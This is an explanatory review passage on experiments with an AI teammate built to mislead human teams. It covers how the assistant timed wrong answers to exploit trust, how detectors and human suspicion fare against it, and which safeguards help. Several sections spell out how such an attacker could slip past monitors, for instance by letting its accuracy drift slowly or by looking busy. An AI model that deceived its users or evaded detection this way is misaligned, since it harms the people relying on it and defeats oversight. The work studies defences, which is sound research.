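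The experiment therefore lacks a control machine that makes the same number of errors at random. Such a machine would deprive the team of the same amount of good advice, but without choosing which questions to get wrong, which player to agree with or when to rebuild trust, so any extra damage from the attacker would have to come from those choices. The researchers could match the two machines by counting the attacker's errors in one team's session and scattering the same number across another team's. The task with the rare signal had a control of this kind, so its difference of 2.2 errors is better evidence of skilful timing than the 24 per cent fall in the trivia game.

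A second comparison machine could follow a simple rule, such as answering wrongly whenever the question is hard. Musaffar and colleagues found that players gave the machine more points on difficult questions, so an error on one does more harm than an error on an easy question. An attacker could use this rule without predicting how trust changes. If the rule did as much harm as the planner, the trust model would not have made the attack more effective.

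A third group should play all 25 rounds with an honest machine, to show how scores change with practice or tiredness. The players showed no sign of getting worse. They chose nearly the same mix of difficulties before and after the attack began, and their average accuracy rose from about 0.42 to 0.45. Practice at dividing points should also have helped, so the comparison with the first ten rounds may understate how much the machine's wrong answers lowered scores.

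Another result gives reason to doubt that the neural network attacker managed trust over time. Musaffar and colleagues refitted the network with between 0 and 24 rounds of history, and its typical prediction error hardly changed. They take this as a sign that people remember only recent events. But the network did about as well with no history at all, when its only inputs were the round number and who was right in the current round. If past wrong answers barely affect the network's predictions, a planner that uses it will calculate that answering wrongly now does little harm later, and that there is little benefit in building up trust first.

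### What the teams learned about each other

In the 2025 text, the clearest trend was that players gave fewer points over time to the machine's answer under the neural network attacker (p < 0.001 for the slope). Under the Beta attacker, this fall was weak. The points given to the best and worst players' answers showed only weak trends, which went in opposite directions under the two attackers. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that teams quickly learned to distrust the machine but did not learn to trust their best player or distrust their worst.

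They suggest that opinions of the machine may have moved faster because experience with systems such as ChatGPT led players to expect a lot from it at first, or because players lost a great deal of trust in it when it got an easy question wrong. The unofficial summary of the 2026 version adds that trust in the machine rose during the honest rounds while trust in the best player fell. It describes this as a bias in favour of automation, but a machine that was right 75 per cent of the time deserved more weight than teammates who were right 42 per cent of the time.

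The same applies to the extra points that players gave the machine on hard questions, which the 2025 text calls overreliance. In the honest rounds, players were right on 36 per cent of hard questions and 55 per cent of easy ones, while the machine's accuracy was set at 75 per cent throughout. Relying on it more for hard questions was therefore sensible. It became harmful only when the machine began to mislead them, and nobody had told the players that this could happen.

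The best player may also have been hard to identify. Suppose one player is right half the time and another 35 per cent of the time. The better player would be tied or behind about one time in three after ten questions, and about one time in six after 25. In about a quarter of Askarisichani and colleagues' trivia teams, members still disagreed after 45 questions about who was most influential. Musaffar and colleagues mention that their players may have been too similar to tell apart.

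The measure is also hard to interpret because it counts points for the option a member chose, not for the member. When the machine repeated the best player's wrong answer, both received the same total. If players withdrew points from that option because they distrusted the machine, the best player's total fell too. Agreement with the machine could also have damaged the best player's reputation, which would help an attacker, but these totals can't separate the two effects. The points each player gave directly to each teammate would be a better guide.

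According to the 2025 text, people came to distrust the machine too late, after it had done significant harm. The table of expected scores suggests that earlier distrust would have helped only a little. Once the machine's accuracy had dropped to around the players' own, the number of points they gave it made almost no difference, and the team needed another good source of answers.

### Replaying the game with language models

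Musaffar and colleagues also tested whether language models would divide the points better than people. The researchers could replay the recorded games because the attacker based its decisions on who had been right, not on how players divided their points. They gave a model the answers, the record of who had been right in earlier rounds and the players' chat, and asked it to divide 100 points. They left out the trivia questions because the models had probably seen the correct answers in training.

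The four models tested were GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly better than the human teams over the whole game, and the other three scored slightly worse. All four did significantly worse during the attack, even though their instructions warned that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose. The human players had received no such warning.

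A model's score rose noticeably when it could read the chat, while limiting its memory to the last three rounds made little difference. The chat contained the players' opinions of the answers, and sometimes of the machine. In one discussion, a player leaned towards an answer only because the AI had given it. A model that reads such remarks can base its appraisals on the players' opinions, so a score similar to people's doesn't show that it would appraise teammates as they do if it played by itself.

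The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost the most during the attack. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that an early mistake grows as such a model works through its reasoning, but also note that these models had scored highest before the attack. The score formula shows that their higher starting scores may be enough to explain their larger losses. A model that gives the machine a weight of 0.6 in the honest rounds scores 1.87, compared with 1.58 for a team that gives it 0.3. If the machine's accuracy then falls to 0.40 and neither changes its weights, the model loses 34 per cent of its score and the team loses 20 per cent.

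These results are now mainly of historical interest because all four models date from early 2025 or before, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The replay also tested one model at a time on recorded human games, although the 2025 title refers to "teams of LLMs" (large language models), which the 2026 title shortens to "LLMs". The later paper by Musaffar and colleagues has other language models try to spot the adversary, but it uses the same recorded sessions, so it does not test the attack on people again.

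### Would the attack work outside the laboratory?

Musaffar and colleagues write in their ethics statement that the attack's limitations make it "largely ineffective in real-world scenarios". Elsewhere in the same text, they call attacks of this kind viable and effective, and warn that the harm could be greater where people don't get immediate feedback. They doubt the attack mainly because the trust model needs an accurate, up-to-date record of who was right, which is available in trivia but not in most work.

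When analysts never discover an error, the attacker can't use it to update its estimate of their trust. But undiscovered errors don't lower the analysts' trust either, so the attacker could do without most of the trust model. The lack of feedback is therefore a good reason to think this particular algorithm would fail, but it gives little reason to expect a team to be safe.

The need to know which answers are right would limit an attacker more. The trivia attacker always knew the right answer, whereas a customs adviser that is right 86 per cent of the time often can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong. But a vendor or intruder who wants to get only one shipment through doesn't need to know about the others, and can change that one recommendation while leaving the rest alone. The planner was built to do as much damage as possible over fifteen rounds, so the experiment provides little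 evidence about a single well-timed betrayal. The trust game comes closer, since the selfish trustee could keep everything in the last round without losing any later investment.

The attacker also saw every player's private answer before giving its own. Many advisers make their recommendation first, so they can't choose which colleague's mistake to support. But an evaluator who records people's first answers to measure reliance creates the same information that the trivia attacker used, which makes the attack easier if the adviser can read it.

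The attack was also harder in the laboratory because the machine couldn't argue for its answers. In Fan and colleagues' study, persuasive explanations kept people's trust in wrong answers fairly high, and an assistant that could join the discussion might do the same. But the students may have been easier to mislead because they hadn't worked with each other or the assistant for long, and they were answering trivia questions. Customs analysts who had worked together for years would know better whose judgement to trust on mixed loads, and might ask why a reliable adviser had suddenly started agreeing with their colleagues' mistakes.

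## Detecting manipulation from a teammate's behaviour

An adversarial teammate has to be right often enough to keep its influence, and an honest one is sometimes wrong, so a single answer is weak evidence of which one a team has. In the trivia experiment, the AI assistant was right 75 per cent of the time while it was honest. If it were right 40 per cent of the time once it turned hostile, a wrong answer would be only 2.4 times as likely from the hostile assistant (60 per cent) as from the honest one (25 per cent). An observer has to collect evidence over many rounds, and the attack continues while they collect it.

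### A test for a fall in accuracy

The simplest detector is a sequential likelihood-ratio test. For each answer, the observer works out how much more likely it would be from the less accurate machine, and multiplies these ratios together as the game goes on:

Wrong answer: 0.60 ÷ 0.25 = 2.4

Right answer: 0.40 ÷ 0.75 = 0.53

The observer raises an alarm when the product reaches a chosen level, such as 20 to 1. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying. A wrong answer then adds 0.875, a right one subtracts 0.629, and the alarm sounds at ln 20, or about 3.0. During the attack, the average gain per round is

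0.6 × 0.875 − 0.4 × 0.629 ≈ 0.27

The test therefore needs about 11 rounds on average to raise an alarm (3.0 ÷ 0.27). The attack in the trivia game lasted 15 rounds, so most of the damage would happen before the alarm, and some attacks would end without triggering one.

This calculation assumes that the observer starts counting when the attack starts. Each honest round lowers the total by 0.25 on average, so ten of them would leave it at −2.5, and the attack would then need about 20 rounds to set off the alarm. A good record thus protects a hostile machine from this detector in the same way that it protects people's trust. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe the usual remedy, a cumulative sum (CUSUM) that never falls below zero:

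W(n) = max(0, W(n − 1) + ℓ(n))

Here ℓ(n) is the amount that the latest answer adds or subtracts. With the alarm at 3.0, this version catches the fall to 0.40 after about ten rounds, and an honest machine sets off a false alarm about once every 140 rounds. An observer who wants fewer false alarms can require evidence of 100 to 1, but that adds about six rounds, so the average detection comes after the attack has ended. A different formula would not remove this trade-off. Xie and colleagues cite proofs that a close variant of CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proofs assume that the observer knows both accuracies and that each answer is independent of the others, but an attacker who plans ahead chooses each answer based on the others.

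The number of rounds the simple test needs depends heavily on how far accuracy falls. A later paper by Musaffar and colleagues on the same teams reports that the assistant attacked in 260 of the 375 rounds in which it could. If every attack was a wrong answer, its accuracy was about 0.31, and the test would need seven rounds. If an attacker let accuracy slip from 0.75 to 0.65, the test would need about 120.

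The test also requires knowing the right answers, which customs analysts rarely learn for the containers they pass. An attacker who wants to get just one shipment through needs only one wrong recommendation, which multiplies the estimated odds of manipulation by at most 2.4, far below any sensible alarm level.

### Why decline doesn't prove intent

The test also responds to a scanner that has drifted out of alignment, or to a new kind of cargo that the adviser has never seen, because either can produce the same run of errors as an attacker. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) shows the same limit in company security software that looks for unauthorised AI agents on employees' computers. In one of its tests, an agent and an ordinary program ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections, and differed only in which remote service they contacted. A detector that ignored which service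 they contacted had to flag both or neither.

An observer looking for evidence of intent has to check which errors the machine makes as well as how many. When the trivia attacker gave a wrong answer, it copied the most accurate player if that player was wrong too. With four options per question, an honest machine that picked among the three wrong ones at random would match that player's mistake one time in three, while the attacker would match it every time. Each match therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by up to three. The true factor is probably lower, because people and machines tend to fall for the same plausible wrong answer. An attacker who knew about the test could pick a different wrong option, though its answer would then have less support from the team.

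In the customs hall, the equivalent sign would be that the shipments the adviser missed all belong to one importer. That would be a good reason to investigate, but the importer might simply pack its containers unusually.

### Language models as observers

In March 2026, Musaffar and colleagues tested whether language models could recognise the hostile assistant from records of the trivia games. Each record contained the players' answers and chat, the assistant's answer, the influence points and the question's difficulty, but not the question itself. The models had to label the assistant's behaviour as helpful or malicious.

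The longest records covered ten rounds, with 25 from the honest phase and 25 from the attack, so a model that guessed would be right half the time. The five-round records were also evenly split. Some models wrote out their reasoning first, and one version of GPT-4.1-mini had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on 50 labelled records.

| Length of record | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | o3, with reasoning | 82.0% |
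| 10 rounds | GPT-4.1, with reasoning | 81.2% |
| 10 rounds | GPT-4.1-mini, with reasoning | 69.4% |
| 10 rounds | GPT-4o, with reasoning | 51.2% |
| 5 rounds | GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned | 82.6% |
| 5 rounds | o3, with reasoning | 82.4% |
| 5 rounds | GPT-4.1, with reasoning | 79.4% |
| 5 rounds | GPT-4.1-mini, no reasoning | 50.0% |

The best results are clearly better than guessing, but the ranking of the top models is unreliable. The paper gives o3's accuracy on ten rounds a 95 per cent confidence interval of 80.4 to 83.6. That is too narrow to account for the uncertainty from having only 50 records, which would give a range of roughly 71 to 93. The paper's interval probably reflects how much the model's answers varied when the researchers repeated the test on the same records.

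OpenAI released all four models in 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones now exist. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what a current model could do.

Several models tended to label everything benign. GPT-4.1-mini without reasoning labelled every five-round record as helpful, and no model without fine-tuning flagged any one-round record. Musaffar and colleagues compare this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with people too readily, and suggest that it extends to other machines.

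The instructions may explain part of this result. They included statements that people can be quick to distrust a helpful AI and that the assistant would be less accurate on harder questions. In the original experiment, however, the researchers had fixed the honest assistant's accuracy at 75 per cent. A model that relied on the hint could attribute any error on a hard question to its difficulty, and nearly half of the questions were hard. When the researchers withheld the difficulty ratings and influence points, three of the four models improved, GPT-4o the most, while o3 got worse. The improvements fit this explanation, but the researchers removed both at once, so we can't tell which mattered.

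Calling one wrong answer benign is also reasonable if hostile machines are rare. If one assistant in 100 is hostile, a wrong answer raises the chance that the assistant that gave it is hostile to only 2 to 3 per cent.

Language models have done badly at a related task, detecting when an AI agent has falsely claimed to have finished a job. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model acting as judge gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen false success than to a real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and on one set of tasks none of the five judges scored above 0.65, even with the full task description. The judges often took a long series of actions as a sign that the agent had finished. The agents in that study were not trying to manipulate anyone, but a manipulator could exploit the same weakness by looking busy.

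### The detector that flagged every attack

To detect an attack as it happens, an observer has to judge one round at a time. Musaffar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 50 single rounds from three teams and tested it on all 550 rounds from the other 22 teams. The model flagged 100 per cent of attacks (its recall) and 17.8 per cent of benign rounds (its false positive rate).

The paper gives recall as a percentage but reports the false positive rate as 0.178, with no percentage sign. The test contained roughly 320 benign rounds, so 0.178 per cent would be about half a false alarm. The figure is therefore almost certainly a fraction, equal to 17.8 per cent, or about 57 false alarms.

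A much simpler rule, flagging every wrong answer, would give nearly the same result as the fine-tuned model. If every attack is a wrong answer, this rule also has a recall of 100 per cent. Its false positives would be the honest assistant's ordinary mistakes, about 55 in the test, or 17 per cent of the benign rounds. The fine-tuned model may have learned only to check whether the assistant was right. According to the abstract, simple heuristics do not easily identify the malicious behaviour, but the paper gives no score for this rule.

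### How often an honest teammate would be accused

To reduce false alarms, the researchers classified an assistant as malicious only after several flags. Accuracy peaked at about 78 per cent when they required three flags. They chose that threshold on the same data they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy would probably be lower on new games.

A rule that counts flags without ever resetting will eventually accuse almost anyone. If the detector flags an honest teammate in a fraction f of rounds, and rounds are independent, the chance of at least three flags in n rounds is

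1 − (1 − f)ⁿ − n · f · (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹ − [n(n − 1) ÷ 2] · f² · (1 − f)ⁿ⁻²

With f at 0.178, this comes to 0.26 for 10 rounds and 0.85 for 25. The true risk is probably higher. The benign rounds in the test include those in which the hostile assistant told the truth, and a detector that flags wrong answers never flags those. All the false alarms would then fall on the honest phase, where the assistant was wrong a quarter of the time. The paper also says that the number of flags must exceed the threshold, which could mean that a threshold of three requires four flags. The table shows the chance of a false accusation in each case:

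| Rounds flagged | Flags needed | Within 10 rounds | Within 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.178 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| 0.178 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

Rounds may not be independent. If errors cluster, for instance because a team chooses several questions on a subject on which the machine is often wrong, some honest machines will accumulate flags faster than the formula predicts and others more slowly.

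If the analysts checked every recommendation, the customs adviser, which is wrong 14 times in 100, would receive its third flag after an average of about 21 containers. At 100 containers a day, it would be accused on the first morning.

False accusations matter most when real attacks are rare. If one adviser in 100 is hostile, and the three-flag rule always detects it, the rule would also lead to false accusations against about 26 of the 99 honest advisers within ten rounds, even at the lowest three-flag rate in the table. Fewer than 4 per cent of accusations would then be correct.

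A team that drops an honest machine because of a false alarm loses its good advice. In the trivia game, that loss would have hurt the team about as much as the attack did. A smuggler's accomplice who wants analysts to abandon a good adviser could therefore exploit the detector by corrupting a few scans and letting the flags against the adviser accumulate.

### What the design of the study leaves open

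Every honest record came from rounds 1 to 10 and every hostile record from rounds 11 to 25. Over that time the players got to know each other, their chat may have become shorter or more relaxed, and they saw more results on which to base their influence points. A fine-tuned model could therefore score well by learning to tell early rounds from late ones, without detecting hostility. The other models had no labelled examples from which to learn this difference, but they might still have treated a team's growing familiarity or tiredness as a sign of hostility. Records from teams whose assistant stayed honest for all 25 rounds would show how often a detector wrongly flags an assistant just because the round is late.

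Another weakness of the five-round test is that the researchers split the records at random between training and testing, so the fine-tuned model could have been trained on other rounds from the teams it was tested on. For the one-round test, they kept the training teams separate from the test teams.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether the models had access to the correct answers. It lists the correct answer as part of each record, then says the models could not access it. However, the instructions in the appendix tell the models they will receive it.

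If the language models did see it, their results are poor, because counting wrong answers should do better. Over ten rounds, an observer could call the assistant hostile whenever it gave at least five wrong answers. The assistant's accuracy was 0.75 in the honest phase and 0.31 under attack, so this rule should be right about 93 per cent of the time. Over five rounds, a cut-off of three wrong answers should be right about 86 per cent of the time. The language models reached 82 and 83 per cent. The attacker lied more towards the end of the game, so counting would work less well early in the attack and better later.

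The instructions in the appendix and the match with the rule that flags every wrong answer both suggest that the models saw the correct answers. If they did not, the accuracy of 82 per cent is more impressive, because it would have to come from the chat, the points and the pattern of answers. Such a detector could help in work where nobody finds out the truth for months. But its judgements might reflect the players' own opinion of the assistant, since the players saw the correct answer after every round and could complain about the assistant in the next one. Running the test again without the answers would show whether the accuracy depends on them.

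None of these detectors was tested against an attacker trying to avoid detection. Musaffar and colleagues list this as a limitation and recommend using such a detector alongside other safeguards. They also did not test their detector during a live game, where a warning would change how the players behave.

### Human suspicion

People can also become suspicious of a machine without counting its errors. *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) treats suspicion as related to distrust but separate from it. It defines a suspicious person as one who is uncertain, thinks that someone may mean harm, and is actively trying to work out what is going on. Chen distrusts the customs adviser if she expects it to be wrong about mixed loads, but she is suspicious if she wonders whether somebody has tampered with it and starts checking its recommendations against the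 shipping documents.

In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) studied suspicion in 32 air force officers who operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. An automated aid called the Sentinel was supposed to warn the officer if a cyberattack interfered with the vehicle. Each officer went through eight missions, and the researchers varied whether an attack took place and whether the Sentinel sent an alert.

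When an attack came without an alert, the officers grew more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. Their decisions also varied widely. 17.2 per cent of responses were less desirable, and the researchers classed 21.9 per cent as overreliance. These percentages fit 11 and 14 responses out of a total of 64, which is two missions per officer. Some officers seem to have treated the lack of an alert from the Sentinel as proof that nothing was wrong, which is a risk with any detector that a team trusts.

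When the Sentinel raised a false alarm, 95.3 per cent of responses were highly desirable, and an alert without an attack did not increase suspicion. False alarms did little harm here, probably because the officers could see that the vehicle was behaving normally. The experiment also included only a few false alarms. *Detecting Shadow AI* warns that a detector which interrupts people every time they do routine work will lose their trust within a day, though this is based on experience rather than measurement.

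Across all missions, officers who were more suspicious performed worse, as judged by the quality and speed of their responses. That doesn't show that suspicion harmed their decisions, because an attack without a warning is harder to handle than a normal mission and could have caused both the suspicion and the poor responses. A researcher could separate the effects of suspicion and mission difficulty by giving all officers the same missions but telling only some of them beforehand about a recent attack, to make them suspicious.

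The evidence on speed is also unclear. Gay, Horowitz and Kim, in *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, report a negative correlation between suspicion and response time. Taken literally, this means suspicious officers responded faster, whereas the 2019 article reports slower responses when an attack came without an alert. The two could agree if the correlation used a score that gave more points for faster responses. In both accounts, an alert alone doesn't make people suspicious, but it prompts them to look for more information, and they become suspicious if they find something wrong.

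Suspicion is therefore most useful when people can check it against independent information. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, studied attacks that feed a false position to a drone's satellite navigation. The operator can compare landmarks in the drone's camera feed with its reported position, so the attacker would have to fake both to avoid detection.

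Without such a check, people's impressions of a teammate are unreliable. In the experiments on altered explanations, participants rated the altered versions about as highly as the genuine ones. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people worked in teams without knowing which members were AI systems. They identified 30.8 per cent of the AI teammates, but also took 27.6 per cent of the human ones for AI. The experiment tested whether people could recognise a machine, not bad intentions, and the AI teammates were not trying to harm anyone. It does show how a team acting on suspicion could exclude some of its human members and keep most of the machines.

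## Protecting the team and restoring calibration

Neither detectors nor people can reliably identify a hostile teammate, so a team also needs protections that work before it has identified one. Some measures apply before people see the machine's advice, some while they weigh it, and others after an error. Nearly all take extra time or lead people to reject some good advice.

### Before people see the advice

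Training can teach people where a machine fails. Analysts who know that the customs adviser often fails on mixed loads, for example, can save their checking for those. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists training and experience among the influences on trust, and says that an obvious error can sometimes help people learn. People often expect too much of a new machine, and *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) suggests showing them what a failure looks like.

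Training covers only how the machine adviser behaved at the time. If an intruder later makes it fail on simple loads, analysts who learned to check only mixed loads will check the wrong ones.

Another early measure is to have people record their own answer before the advice appears, so that they have something to compare it with. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites earlier research in which people made better decisions this way. But in the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, answering first made no clear difference to accuracy.

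Asking people to answer before they see an AI's advice does not remove overtrust either. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had disagreed with it, doctors switched to its answer 26 per cent of the time if their trust was high and 8 per cent if it was lower. First answers can also help an attacker. The trivia players answered alone before every attack, and the hostile assistant used their answers to choose whose mistake to support. Software should therefore lock the adviser's recommendation before the adviser can read anyone's first answer.

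A full unaided judgement of every container would use up much of the time the adviser saves. A team could ask for unaided first answers only on mixed loads and on the random sample it needs to measure reliance.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Forced reflection interrupts people at the moment of decision so that they examine the advice instead of accepting it out of habit. Buçinca and colleagues compared three versions. In one, people answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they pressed a button.

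The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, with reasons, and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. These were the results for picking the ingredient:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
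| Right choice, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forced reflection also did not significantly improve the overall score. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72 per cent of the time with immediate advice and 67 per cent with forced reflection. Forced reflection therefore raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right, probably because people rejected some good advice.

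At those rates, forced reflection improves accuracy only if the machine is wrong more than about one time in five. The customs adviser is wrong 14 times in 100, so the measure would slightly lower the analysts' accuracy until a fault or an attacker made the adviser worse. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate, but the comparison shows why a team might reserve forced reflection for difficult or dangerous cases. A 30-second wait on each of 100 containers would also take 50 minutes of an analyst's day.

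The three versions did not differ measurably, so the experiment can't show which to choose. Participants found them more complex than immediate advice, and those who performed better when the system's suggestions were wrong tended to like and trust it less. A designer who chose the version that users rated highest could therefore be choosing the one that protects them least from wrong suggestions.

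The benefit also varied between people. Among those who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the others it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. Both groups improved about equally at spotting the ingredient.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase mental effort and worsen performance. It also says the 2021 experiment required people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of that experiment's three versions asked them to.

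### Warning people when they choose badly

A warning that appears only when someone seems to be relying on the wrong party takes less time. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested such warnings with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone inspect the road or inspected a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather and 50 per cent in a storm.

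Okamura and Yamada did not ask about trust. They inferred overtrust when two conditions held:

- The person chose the drone, which suggests that they trusted it more than themselves.
- The person would in fact have been more accurate than the drone.

The warning appeared if both held at the current checkpoint and at one or more of the previous two. Different groups saw or heard different warnings, with these results during the storm:

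| Warning | Inspected by the person | Right results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 37% | 62% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 63% | 72% |

Participants had learned beforehand that the weather could affect the drone, and a gauge on the screen showed its reliability falling. Without a warning, they still relied on the drone almost as much as before. So information about a machine's limits may have little effect unless something prompts people to use it.

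Only the written message clearly increased manual inspection compared with no warning. It also improved people's ability to tell damaged road from sound road, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. The gain in accuracy is probably real, because people were right in 86 per cent of their manual inspections during the storm. Raising manual inspection from 22 to 63 per cent should therefore raise accuracy from about 58 to 73 per cent, close to the observed change. A manual inspection took about five seconds longer than an automatic one, so the extra checking added about two seconds per checkpoint on average.

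The results come from 116 of the 194 participants because the others flew the drone off course and ran out of time. The written message came close to telling people what to do, so they may have obeyed it without changing their view of the drone. The researchers controlled the drone's true reliability, which a real warning system would have to estimate.

A later method, the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, decides whether to show a person a cue by first predicting whether they will rely on the machine with the cue and without it. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* groups it with systems that try to spare people from constantly monitoring information.

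### Responding to high and low trust

Srinivasan and Thomason adapted an AI's advice to each person's trust in it. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the next recommendation came with an explanation supporting it. If it was above 8, the next recommendation came with reasons it might be wrong, or with a 10-second pause before the person could decide.

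Most of the tests used a simulated AI, with 30 people per group answering science questions or 20 doctors per group making diagnoses. In a further test, two groups of 30 people answered science questions with help from a real language model, Llama 3.1. These are the results for cases where the person's first answer differed from the model's:

| Trust before the decision | Measure | Same advice for everyone | Advice adapted to trust |
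|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Right advice rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Wrong advice accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Either | Right final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The sum of the two error rates also fell, from 83.5 to 68.2 per cent, so any increase in good advice rejected was smaller than the drop in wrong advice accepted. Always showing explanations worked less well and made doctors' diagnoses worse. Pauses reduced overreliance when trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

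The size of the benefit is uncertain for two reasons. In the tests with the simulated AI, supporting explanations came with a 15-second wait, so people may have gained from the delay as well as the content. The comparison above also covers only moments of very high or low trust, and because the interventions can change people's trust, they may change which people and problems it includes.

The language model wrote ten separate chains of reasoning for each question and recommended the most common answer. When trust was high, it also showed a chain that reached the other answer, if one existed. Such a chain was more likely to exist when the model was uncertain, so part of the benefit may have come from revealing that uncertainty.

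All these interventions responded to trust that people reported. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from the AI's record and people's answers, using 45 sessions to develop their methods and 30 to test them. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of moments flagged as high or low trust that are correct with the share of actual moments found. No method scored above 0.5 for either high or low trust. A method with that score might find half of the moments of high trust, with half of its flags wrong. For now, a team that wants this protection has to keep asking people to rate their trust.

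High trust isn't necessarily overtrust. If an adviser is far more accurate than its user, interrupting the user whenever trust exceeds 8 could do harm. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the machine's actual ability instead of using a fixed threshold.

### Limiting the machine's weight

A team can also limit how much its decision depends on the machine, whatever its members think of it. In the trivia game that Musaffar and colleagues used, the team scored the influence points that its three players placed on right answers. If the machine is right with probability q and the people with probability h, changing the machine's average weight from a to a′ changes the expected score by

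3 · (a′ − a) · (q − h)

With h at 0.43, as estimated for those teams, a limit of 0.2 on a machine that would otherwise have a weight of 0.4 has these effects:

| Machine's weight | Score if it is right 75% of the time | Score if it is right 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.07 |
| 0.2 | 1.48 | 1.18 |
| Effect of the limit | −0.19 | +0.11 |

If p is the probability of the second case, the limit raises the average score only when 0.108p is greater than 0.192(1 − p), that is, when p is above 64 per cent. At that threshold, the machine's expected accuracy is 43 per cent, the same as the people's. The threshold doesn't depend on the weights. Above it, the team would do best on average by ignoring the machine, and below it by setting no limit. A limit between these extremes reduces the team's risk by halving the gap between the good case and the bad one, from 0.60 points to 0.30.

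Few teams would start out as much as 64 per cent sure that a machine is bad. Suppose one machine in 100 is bad. Each wrong answer triples the odds that a machine is bad, and each right answer divides them by three. The machine would have to give five more wrong answers than right ones before the limit was worthwhile.

The calculation changes if errors differ in cost, but only if the costly ones are more common in one case than in the other. If every container mattered ten times as much, the cost and the benefit of the limit would both be ten times as large, and the threshold would stay at 64 per cent. An attacker, however, would choose the containers that matter most. If each point lost to the attack counts k times as much as a point of good advice lost, the threshold becomes

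0.192 ÷ (0.192 + 0.108k)

This is 15 per cent for k = 10 and under 2 per cent for k = 100, so a limit can make sense even when an attack is unlikely.

Some errors also do more harm than others. In customs, a wrong "open" wastes an inspection, while a wrong "pass" may let a weapon through. Amara, Boris and Chen could follow every "open" but require a second analyst to confirm a "pass" on high-risk shipments. This would protect them from the worse error but take up a second analyst's time. An attacker could still exploit the rule by making the adviser recommend "open" for so many harmless containers that inspectors fall behind.

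### Repairing and lowering trust after an error

Once people have seen an error, their trust may fall too far or not far enough. De Visser and colleagues call attempts to raise trust "trust repair" and attempts to lower it "trust dampening". Repair includes apologies, explanations and promises to improve. Dampening includes warning of a likely failure, admitting limits and asking for help. Dampening is useful when a machine has succeeded by luck or has made an error that nobody noticed.

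Under one theory, a robot should predict when its performance will surprise its teammates and warn them. If it then fails, it can refer back to the warning. If it fails without warning them, it needs to repair their trust. If it warns them and then succeeds, it may have lowered their trust unnecessarily, and they may refuse advice they should have taken. The theory was proposed without an experiment to test it, and it assumes that teammates are well-meaning and sincere.

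Experiments suggest that attempts to repair trust have limited effect. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert combined 22 studies of robots and found that apologies don't always work. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and that trust falls further when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler kinds of repair.

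In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot apologised after a staged failure. Trust partly recovered, but people's view of the robot's communication improved more than their view of its competence. The paper recommends adding corrective action to the apology and, after repeated errors, switching the robot to a mode in which people verify its work. Participants became less willing to give the robot work after two errors. A limit of two errors would be too strict for the customs adviser, which would make its second error after about 14 containers on average.

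Repairing trust restores calibration only if trust has fallen below the machine's actual reliability. If one false alarm makes Chen expect 60 right recommendations in 100, a record of 86 in 100 is a good reason for her to trust the adviser more. If the error came from a misaligned scanner, the earlier record no longer describes the machine, so she needs evidence that the scanner was fixed and some checked results from after the fix, neither of which an apology provides.

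### How an attacker could use the protections

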